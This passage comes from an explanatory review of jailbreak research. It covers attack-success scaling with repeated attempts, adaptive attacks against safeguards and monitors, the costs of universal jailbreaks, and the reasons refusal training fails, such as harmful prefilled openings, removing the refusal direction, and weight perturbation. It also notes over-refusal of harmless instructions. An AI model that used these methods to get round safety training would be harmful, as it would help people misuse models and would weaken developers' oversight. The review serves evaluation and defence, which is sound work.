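Feng and colleagues predicted ASR@1000 from only 100 of their 10,000 attempts at each request, with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points across the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The obvious method, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N and averages the results, had a mean error of 12.04 points.

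The obvious method wrongly treats requests with no observed successes as impossible. Suppose a request has a true success probability of 0.5%. There is about a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and the method then predicts that the request will never succeed. But it has a 99% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the obvious method predicted a success rate of 77%, SABER predicted 89%, and the true rate was 93%. SABER does better because it uses the requests with a few successes to estimate how many of the requests with none are difficult rather than impossible.

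Very small tests can work too. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, ten attempts per request were enough to predict ASR@50 within a quarter of a point, while the obvious method missed by 23 points. That was a favourable case, and the evidence is narrow because Feng and colleagues tested only two models, neither at the frontier, on a single set of requests. The remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates.

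The same experiment includes a real counterpart to the four imaginary safeguards. On the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack called ADV-LLM succeeded more often than random text changes did, at about 27% versus 15% according to the fitted distributions. By 15 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on more requests than ADV-LLM, and by 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

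The fitted parameters explain the reversal. For ADV-LLM, they were α = 0.16 and β = 0.44, which give a distribution with two peaks. ADV-LLM succeeded quickly on some requests and made slow progress on the rest. For the random changes, they were α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, which give a single peak at zero with a tail, and retries kept raising the success rate. A developer who ranked the two attacks by ASR would put ADV-LLM first, even though the random changes are the greater threat when attackers are persistent.

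A Beta distribution assumes that every request has some chance of success, however small, so ASR@N must approach 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests never succeeds, so ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. No finite test can confirm that share, because a request that has failed 10,000 times in a row could still have a 0.03% chance of success per attempt. Someone with 100,000 attempts would then almost certainly succeed.

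### Power law, drifting exponent or exponential

Researchers agree on how to calculate ASR@N from the success probabilities, but they disagree about the requests with the smallest probabilities. Those requests determine how the curve behaves at large N, and there is the least data on them.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that the curve changes type when the attack is strong enough. They study text that an attacker adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. (They call this prompt injection, but it is a jailbreak in the usual sense, because the attacker writes the whole input.) With no added text or a weak version of it, they find the familiar power law. With a strong version, the unbroken share falls as

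1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

The last factor is exponential and eventually outweighs the rest, so the unbroken share falls exponentially. Halder and colleagues describe this as exponential growth in the success rate, but a success rate can't exceed 100%.

The exponential factor appears when there is a floor, a minimum chance of failure per attempt that even the safest request has. If that floor is 1%, on average at most 0.99^N of the requests remain unbroken after N attempts, which is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Without a floor, μ is zero and only the power law remains. Schaeffer and colleagues had already derived a formula of this type for one distribution whose minimum is above zero, so the new part is the claim that strong attacks create a floor.

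To explain why they would, Halder and colleagues borrow a model from the physics of disordered magnets. In this model, possible answers form clusters, some of them unsafe, and the added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls the AI towards the unsafe clusters. Some requests stay almost perfectly safe when the field is weak, but none do when it is strong.

Halder and colleagues' main evidence is a contrast between two models under attack. A stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to the power law, while Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, departed from it substantially. They also report similar trends for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, two attack methods and two sets of requests.

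Biroli disputes both the power law and the change to an exponential. The density of Biroli's log-normal distribution shrinks faster near zero than any power of p, so it implies fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does. The exponent b keeps rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N. In Biroli's data, b rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, without levelling off.

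The exponent of a Beta curve also rises before it levels off at α, so a rising exponent alone doesn't show which model is right. A better test is how well each model predicts new results. Biroli fitted both to the first 100 attempts and compared their forecasts with the results of up to 10,000. The log-normal model's forecast of the unbroken share was off by a factor of about 1.2 for both open AI models tested, while the Beta model of Feng and colleagues was off by a factor of 1.7 for one and 1.9 for the other. The log-normal model still had smaller errors when Biroli repeated the comparison with stricter judges, and it also did better on requests that weren't used to fit either model. A plain power law was sometimes wrong by a factor of 20.

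This is good evidence against a fixed exponent, at least for small open models under random disturbances. It also fits errors reported elsewhere: GPT-4o's curve bent below the power law, Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low where success rates were high, and SABER's remaining errors were mostly underestimates. A developer who extrapolates with a power law should expect the true ASR@N to be somewhat higher. The difference is often modest, though. If the forecast unbroken share is 10% and the true share is 5%, the error in ASR@N is five percentage points.

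Biroli offers a simpler explanation of the exponential than a floor, which is that any test set has a hardest request. Once N is well above 1/p for that request, it is the only one likely to remain unbroken, and the average becomes that request's exponential curve divided by the number of requests. A larger set would contain harder requests, so the slower fall would last longer. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets from 400 requests, and the exponential began later in larger subsets. Llama 3 8B may be an earlier example of the same effect, if its 159 test requests happened to include no very hard ones.

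The choice of judge could produce an exponential too. In Biroli's tests on Qwen2.5-3B, the exponential appeared within 10,000 attempts under a lenient judge but not under a stricter one. People who read samples of the flagged answers agreed that they were harmful in 14% of cases for the lenient judge and 79% for the stricter one. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 500, whatever the request. Every request then has an apparent success probability of at least 0.2% per attempt. Within a few thousand attempts, nearly every request will seem to have succeeded, including any for which the model never gives a harmful answer.

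Halder and colleagues could still be right. Biroli shows that a finite set can produce the exponential, but not that one produced theirs. The two projects also studied different attacks. Biroli says the log-normal model doesn't cover the methods Halder and colleagues used, because those methods build on earlier attempts instead of drawing each one afresh.

Halder and colleagues found differences between strong and weak attacks and between strong and weak models, but both explanations predict these differences, so they don't settle the question either. Suppose the hardest request in a set has a success probability of one in 100,000, and a stronger attack raises that to one in 500. In a test with 10,000 attempts, even the hardest request will now almost certainly succeed at least once, and the curve will turn exponential whether or not a floor exists. Attacking a weaker model has the same effect.

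A test with the same attack, model and judge but many more requests would decide whether there is a real floor or the set is running out of hard requests. With a real floor, the exponential should begin at about the same number of attempts whatever the size of the set. Otherwise, it should begin later in a larger set, and the size of the delay would help to identify the distribution. With the spread that Biroli fitted for Qwen2.5-7B, the exponential should begin after about three times as many attempts when the set grows from 400 requests to 4,000. With a Beta distribution and an α of 0.4, it should begin after about 300 times as many.

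Halder and colleagues could first check this without new attacks by drawing random subsets of different sizes from the requests they have already tested, as Biroli did, and seeing whether the start of the exponential moves. They would also need people to read the successful answers to the hardest requests, because those few answers determine where the floor appears to be, and a judge's mistakes matter most there.

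## Can a safeguard that stops most attacks fail completely against one?

A safeguard can block most known attacks and still do almost nothing against one of them. An attacker whose first attack fails can try another, so an average over attacks can be misleading in the same way as an average over requests.

In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 30 published jailbreak attacks and tested them on ten models, using the same harmful requests and judge throughout. The most resistant model was GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, with a mean attack success rate of 9.13%. Half the attacks never succeeded against it, but one succeeded on 82% of requests and another on 51%.

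Those two attacks account for nearly half of the mean. The other 28 average about 5%, which would have been the mean on a benchmark that happened to leave those two out.

| Model | Mean ASR over 30 attacks | Weakest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.1% | 0% | 82% |

From the top row to the bottom, the mean falls by 88% but the highest rate falls by only 18%. The more resistant models block many more attacks, but someone who knows the most effective attack succeeds nearly as often against them as against the less resistant models.

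The most effective attack also differs from model to model. One attack succeeded on 94% of requests to GPT-5.1 and on every request to Qwen3-14B, a small open model, but never on GPT-OSS-120B. The best general approach varies too. On GPT-4, attacks that adjust to the model's answers had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that draw many candidates at random. On GPT-5.1, the random attacks did better, averaging 50.9% compared with 26.8% for those that adjust.

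Attack success rates of zero are less certain than the high rates, because one success proves that an attack can work, while a failure only rules out the version the tester ran. Fang and colleagues used the default settings from each attack's original paper, and most of those papers had reported results on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Other settings might have worked better on newer models.

### Variants of one attack

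Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, show how much the settings matter and propose two measures to report alongside the ASR. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between an attack's best variant and its average variant, as a share of the best:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all variants do equally well and approaches 1 if only a few work. Union Coverage is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds:

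Union Coverage = (requests on which any variant succeeds) / (all requests)

Their first example is an attack called PAIR on Mistral-7B, a small open model. They ran three versions of the attack at three lengths each, which makes nine variants, on 100 harmful requests. The best variant succeeded on 69% of requests and the mean was 39.7%, so

VSM = (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.425

The average variant therefore did 42.5% worse than the one a typical paper would put in its abstract. At the greatest length, the three versions succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 88%. That combined figure would have been 69% if they had all succeeded on the same easy requests, and about 93% if their successes had been unrelated. Because 88% is much closer to 93%, a developer who blocked only the requests the best version succeeded on would leave many others open.

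Some of that gain may come from extra attempts rather than from differences between the versions. Running the best version three times would probably also have raised its 69%, but the experiment didn't include that comparison. Union Coverage is still the right number for a defender, because an attacker doesn't care where the gain comes from.

The VSM is harder to interpret because it depends on which variants the tester includes. In the second example, another attack on Mistral-7B had 36 settings, with a best ASR of 81%, a mean of 15.94% and a VSM of 0.803. Fifteen of those settings never succeeded. Without them, the VSM would be 0.66, although the attack would be just as dangerous and Union Coverage would still be 100%.

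Applied to the 30 different attacks in Fang and colleagues' experiment, the same formula gives 0.21 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 0.69 for GPT-5.1 and 0.89 for GPT-OSS-120B. The average is the least reliable guide to the worst case for the model with the best average.

### Attacks designed for the safeguard

Developers often test a safeguard against a fixed list of known attacks. These tests may not show whether it would stop an adaptive attack, which someone designs with knowledge of the safeguard they want to defeat.

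In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks against 12 existing safeguards. Most of the safeguards' original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

| Kind of safeguard | Number | Success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt defences | 3 | 95% or more on all three |
| Training against known attacks | 3 | 96% on one, 100% on two |
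| Filters | 4 | 90% or more on three, 71% on one |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% on one, every case on the other |

The developers of one of the training methods had reported that attacks against it succeeded 2% of the time, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. Against two of the prompt defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

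Nasr and colleagues ran GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, as an agent, with no added safeguard and then with each of seven. The benchmark's fixed prompt injection had a success rate of 0% in all eight cases. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time with no added safeguard and between 47% and 81% of the time with one. The 81% figure excludes some tasks that the filter made impossible, so it doesn't mean that the filter made the model easier to attack. A tester who used only the fixed attack would have given the model a perfect score with or without an added safeguard.

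The comparison is slightly unfair to the safeguards because the fixed attack was a single template, while the adaptive search could query the system up to 800 times per scenario and had access to the filters' scores. Part of the rise therefore comes from repeated attempts, but successful searches usually didn't need many. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, the median successful search took 14 to 46 queries, depending on the safeguard.

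The filter lowered the adaptive attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same systems. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

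Most submissions failed. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the secret-based checks reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. But people found 69 successful attacks against that check across all the models in the competition.

An attacker's progress can be sudden too. In some of the experiments, the attacker was a language model that learned from its results. Against one of the secret-based checks, its score stayed low, then jumped once it had a few partial successes to build on. Against other safeguards, its score rose smoothly. The score was a training signal rather than a success rate, so this suggests, but doesn't show, that a long run of failed attacks isn't good evidence that the next one will fail.

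### From one request to a whole domain

Increasing attacker effort, measured in attempts, hours or dollars, is another way to stress a safeguard. When the attacker works on each request separately, some requests take far more effort than others. Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, tested 40 open models with an attack that requires access to the weights, and all 100 requests eventually succeeded on every model. On one model, the median request took one round of work and the hardest took 316. On another, the median was two and the maximum was 926. The averages imply that the hardest request took 71% of the total effort on the first model and 55% on the second.

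A long tail like this protects the hardest requests only if the attacker has to start again for each one. A universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every harmful request in a domain, removes that protection.

Suppose a domain contains 100 harmful requests and each takes 200 attempts to break separately. An attacker who works through them in order will have broken 10% after 2,000 attempts, half after 10,000 and all of them after 20,000, so the degradation profile is a straight line. Another attacker spends the same 20,000 attempts looking for a universal jailbreak. The failure rate stays at zero throughout the search, then jumps to 90% when the attacker tries the jailbreak on all 100 requests, which takes only 100 more attempts.

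A universal jailbreak also makes the attacker harder to notice. A serious project, such as making a weapon, needs many answers. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, getting 20 answers takes about 200 attempts, and the 180 refusals give a monitor many chances to flag the attacker. With a universal jailbreak that works 90% of the time, getting the same 20 answers takes about 22 attempts, and only about two fail.

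The search also has to succeed only once, because other people can copy a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, calls such a jailbreak a "reusable key" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Until the developer finds out and blocks it, the next attack takes almost no effort.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests took 10 minutes on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long.

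Experts spent the 10 minutes finding and applying an attack that was already public, and the seven hours developing a new one. Once a developer blocks every public attack, experts have to develop their own, so the measured time can jump without any gradual strengthening in between.

The experts took longer to get past the stronger safeguard, but the jailbreak they found worked about as well as the one for the weaker safeguard. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and the answers they produced were nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model with no safeguards. Its review covers models released up to October 2025.

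Protection can also differ within one model, depending on the type of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Jailbreaking recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the stronger protection to companies' deliberate investment in protecting particular subjects, which would explain why a model can seem very secure in its developer's tests and very weak on social media a day later.

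Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and luck is one reason it is rough. If the experts had the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of searching, the measured times for two equally strong models would differ at least threefold in about half of comparisons and at least 40-fold in about 5%. The large gaps probably reflect real differences between safeguards, but a model that takes six hours to jailbreak isn't clearly stronger than one that takes two.

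### The price of a universal jailbreak

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study for FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured the effort of jailbreaking a model in dollars. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In June and July 2026, they tested four leading models with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations chosen by an experienced attacker.

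| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random (of 1,000) | Universal jailbreaks, expert (of 500) | Average cost, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were about 2% and 46%. On the other two models, expertise made no difference to the number of universal combinations.

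The dollar figures are better for ranking models than for pricing an attack. The $58 is the total spent on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend to find and confirm just one, adjusting for near-duplicates. That came to $102 to $206 on Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, FAR.AI's summary for general readers gives $24, compared with $206 by the second method. Both methods also assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

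Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a working combination by random search would cost at least about $14,200 for either Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 would work. An attacker choosing at random should then expect to try more than 300 before finding one that works, and the $14,200 is the estimated cost of those attempts. The figure is the same for all 12 pairs of model and domain in which the random search found nothing, so it reflects the size of the test more than the strength of either model. There may also be no working combination to find, however much an attacker spends.

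Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two that failed in other domains. This matches the uneven protection that Davies describes. Protection also changed unevenly between versions of Grok. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

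The judge's errors may partly explain the biology result. When people checked its verdicts, they found it had missed a third of the real successes in biology. If it missed a third of them for every jailbreak, one that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67% and wouldn't count as universal. The ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 show that the misses can't be spread that evenly, but the judge could still have missed a few universal jailbreaks for biology. Its errors are a less likely explanation for the zeros on Claude and GPT. People read 200 sampled answers from earlier versions of those models and, after a second review, found no successful jailbreaks among them.

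A more serious limitation is that Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses. The safeguards in Nasr and colleagues' experiments had also looked strong against known attacks. So two models passing this test doesn't contradict AISI's finding of a universal jailbreak in every system, because AISI's experts were free to invent new attacks. The leaderboard shows that by July 2026 two leading developers had blocked a large set of low-effort attacks and two hadn't.

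### The gap between attacker and target

An attacker's skill matters as well as the time they spend. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) used language models as attackers, after training them not to refuse the job. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and measured the capability of both models with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They counted an attack on a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked.

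To compare scores, they used the logit, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%:

logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The capability gap δ is the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's score. The median of their fitted curves is

logit(ASR) = 1.73 × δ − 0.79

This makes the attack success rate (ASR) an S-shaped function of the gap in ability between attacker and target. Against a target that scores 70% on the test, an attacker that scores 46% would succeed on about 7% of requests, an equally capable attacker on about 31%, and one that scores 86% on about 71%. The curve is steep where the two are close in ability, so a modest change in either can change the ASR substantially.

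The S shape is partly a product of the method, because a straight line in logits always becomes an S when converted to percentages. The better evidence is that most of the 29 targets fitted the pattern well, including leading closed models that Panfilov and colleagues left out when fitting one of the curves. Four early Llama models were much more resistant than their scores predicted, which suggests that heavy safety training can outweigh a difference in capability.

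AISI's data give less support to the idea that greater capability makes models more resistant to attack. In a public competition with human attackers, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance. One possible reason this differs from Panfilov and colleagues' result is that people reuse whatever worked on the last request, whereas the attackers in that study started afresh each time. The human attackers may also have been skilled enough to be on the flat upper part of the curve, where a somewhat more capable target makes little difference.

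Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them in capability. This depends on people continuing to use attacks similar to the four methods in the experiment, without help from AI. The curve also implies that models already in use will become more vulnerable over time, because their capability is fixed at release while the models available to attackers keep improving. In the example above, the same target goes from failing on 7% of requests to failing on 71% without any change to its safeguards.

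## Why does refusal training sometimes give way all at once?

A model can refuse a harmful request on one attempt and answer it in full on the next. A small change to the start of the reply, the model's weights or the conversation can also turn a refusal into a full answer. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms that could explain why such small differences can change the outcome. Most of their evidence comes from small open models, because the experiments need access to a model's internal workings.

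### The first words of the reply

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. A reply that begins with "I cannot" will therefore most likely continue as a refusal, while one that begins by agreeing will most likely go on to answer.

Refusal training relies heavily on this tendency, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They took versions of two small models, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, that had no refusal training and made them begin each reply with a few words of refusal. The most effective opening, five words long, cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These rates were about as low as those of the versions with refusal training.

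They then compared the trained and untrained versions token by token along a set of harmful answers. At each position, they calculated how far the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

divergence = sum over all tokens w of P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

Here P is the trained model's probability for a token and Q is the untrained model's. The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later. So once a reply gets past its opening without a refusal, the trained model continues much as the untrained one would. When Qi and colleagues supplied the start of a harmful answer, the trained models' attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

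Refusal training sometimes gives way all at once partly because people who write example refusals don't write answers that start helpfully and then stop. Later training scores the model's own replies, but once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that could receive a bad score.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason why training affects a refusal's opening words most. Standard training raises the correct next token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token, so poor predictions change most. Before refusal training, a model gives the opening words of a refusal a low probability, so training changes their scores a lot. After "I cannot fulfil your", the model already gives the remaining words a high probability,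 so training changes their scores little.

Lyu and colleagues prove that the force on later tokens vanishes as *p* approaches 1. But in their measurements on two Llama models, the average probability levelled off at only about a half, where later tokens still receive about half of the maximum force. The argument therefore explains why training affects the opening more, but not why it would barely affect the rest. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also traces the effect to a learning signal that weakens over the course of a reply.

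Testers can gradually increase the stress on refusal training by lengthening a harmful opening one token at a time. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) measured refusal rates after openings of up to 2,500 tokens. On AdvBench, the refusal rates of several open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 tokens, or about 20 words. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, withstood longer openings but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

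Training on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals made the refusal rate fall much less steeply. After 500 tokens, a Gemma model trained this way still refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the collection, while the ordinary version refused at most 1.3%. Zhang and colleagues describe this training as merely pushing the failure point deeper, but for Gemma it also made the failure more gradual.

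These curves are direct measurements, but they have two limitations. Zhang and colleagues counted a refusal only if a standard refusal phrase appeared within the next 50 tokens, so a model that drifted into vague or harmless text counted as a failure. The attacker also must be able to write the start of the model's reply. Anyone running an open model can do that, but a company can block it on its own service.

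More recent work suggests that shallowness is a matter of degree. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much less likely training makes each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the baseline training made a typical token about 27 times less likely, so even the baseline had some effect well past the opening. A method that introduces the training examples in stages made a typical token in that range about 8,000 times less likely.

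Protecting more of the opening doesn't solve the whole problem. Lyu and colleagues found that a reply can turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current refusal training as shallow and proposes that the model write an assessment of the request before deciding whether to answer. The effect of training then spreads across the assessment instead of being concentrated at the first token. But replacing the model's decision with the opposite one still made the reply correspondingly safer or less safe, so much of the reply's safety still depends on one point in the text.

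### Models that reason first

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they reply, so whether they refuse could be settled at any point in the reasoning or the reply. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. They generated five chains of reasoning for each request and five replies from each chain. Replies from the same chain were much more alike in whether they refused than replies from different chains. With GPT-OSS-20B, the chain of reasoning almost completely determined whether the model refused.

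To find where the outcome was settled, the researchers chose 32 requests per model for which different chains of reasoning led to opposite outcomes, then regenerated the rest of the text from successive points in the reasoning. In a small Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. For one request about identity theft, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

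OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason about safety rules, whereas the Llama model has no documented training of that kind. That could explain the difference, but comparing two models can't establish it. The requests were also chosen for their all-or-nothing outcomes, so the experiment shows where such outcomes are decided, but not how common they are.

### One direction or several

At each token, a model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a particular combination of the numbers and often corresponds to something recognisable, such as the language the text is written in.

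*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that chat models' refusals depend on a single direction in their activations. When the researchers removed this direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions began to give unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions too.

If one signal controls refusal, a gradual change in the signal can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose the probability of refusal depends on the strength of the signal, *s*, as follows:

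P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

When *s* falls from 4 to 2, the probability of refusal falls from 98% to 88%. It falls to 50% when *s* reaches 0, and to 12% when *s* reaches −2. So as a strong signal weakens, the model loses little protection at first and then a lot. This pattern is inferred, because the 2024 experiment compared the intact signal with its complete removal and didn't measure the failure rate in between.

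Later work casts doubt on the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes experiments from 2025 in which researchers found families of directions that can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because a task is beyond the model's abilities. Each category had its own direction, and removing one direction left other components of refusal in place.

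Strengthening or weakening any of these directions produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The internal structure is more complicated than the 2024 account, but it still affects behaviour much like a single dial, so the existence of separate directions does not necessarily mean that refusal fails piece by piece.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction made all four of their reasoning models more compliant, but less reliably than it does with ordinary chat models. It also typically lowered the models' scores on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

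Other work separates recognising harm from refusing. *Minionese* cites evidence that the two correspond to different directions in a model's activations, and that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the activations still mark the request as harmful. In their experiment with harmful openings, Zhang and colleagues also found that a model could still recognise harm after its refusals had collapsed. They inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply, and a simple classifier reading the activations at that marker could tell harmful replies from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy. Inserting the marker also brought Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens.

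Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to estimate from a reasoning model's activations how likely the model was to refuse, and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In models with poor safety records, the estimate rose, stayed high, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. In models with better records, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, there was little or no drop.

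Yin and colleagues trained the classifier on only 256 examples, using the last token of each, so its estimates elsewhere in the text could be off. But they also traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Suppressing about 3% of them brought the attack success rate of poorly protected models below 10%, which is good evidence that the drop is real. The drop helps to explain why a model might answer a request that its activations mark as harmful. But because this sudden change occurs along the length of a single text, it doesn't explain how the failure rate grows under pressure.

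Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) prove in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* that, under certain assumptions, small changes to a request can each move a model slightly from refusing towards answering without altering the harmful meaning the model detects. These changes add up until the model answers. The theory assumes an attacker can vary the input smoothly, whereas real text changes one whole token at a time, so it gives a plausible account of how gradual internal change could lead to sudden failure but doesn't predict where the switch will happen.

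### The safety basin

Changing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, is another way to put refusal training under stress. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, disturbed the weights by increasing amounts and measured the ASR each time. If θ stands for the original weights and *d* for a direction in which to change them, the safety landscape is the curve

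f(α) = ASR of the model with weights θ + αd

plotted against α, the size of the change. Peng and colleagues chose *d* at random and scaled it to match the weights in each layer of the model, so α = 0.1 means a change one-tenth as large as the weights themselves.

They measured this curve for four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 80 harmful requests. Near α = 0, the ASR stayed low and almost flat. Farther from 0 in either direction, it rose so steeply that they compared it to a step function. They call this shape a "safety basin". A 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model had a wider basin than the 7-billion-parameter version.

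Peng and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, so the top of the walls doesn't necessarily represent harmful answers. At α = 0.5 in either direction, the small Llama 2 model produced gibberish. At α = −0.25, it answered a request about computer viruses in fluent English, so it began to lose refusals before it lost coherence. A basin also appeared when a second judge assessed harmfulness instead of looking for refusal phrases. The tested points, about 0.05 apart, were too widely spaced to show how steep the walls are.

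General capability seemed to decline differently from safety. Peng and colleagues gave the small Llama 2 model multiple-choice tests in algebra, history and foreign policy while changing its weights along one random direction. The scores showed no flat stretch or sudden drop, and some were highest a short distance from the original weights. Peng and colleagues concluded that the basin shape is unique to safety.

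Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found otherwise. They tested general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety on three newer models, and all four had basins. The safety basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but much narrower in a Mistral model. Basins widened during training and were wider in larger models, while a Qwen model with only half a billion parameters had smooth curves. (Scoring also matters: the basins gave way to smooth curves when the benchmark measured probabilities instead of right and wrong answers.)

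The later evidence is stronger because it covers more models and complete benchmarks, whereas Peng and colleagues tested one model on three subjects. The sudden loss of safety under random changes is probably part of a broader pattern in which large models keep working under disturbance up to a point and then fail.

Random changes are also a weak test, because they can miss the few directions in which a small change makes a model fail suddenly. Chen and colleagues estimate with 99% confidence that, for Qwen2.5-7B, small changes in more than 90% of all directions leave safety completely intact. When they instead searched for the most damaging direction, performance collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

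They also prove a limit on the damage that fine-tuning, meaning further training on new data, can do. Suppose a model has an average safety score of *p* when random noise of typical size σ disturbs each weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights a total distance *D*, the average score under the same noise is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

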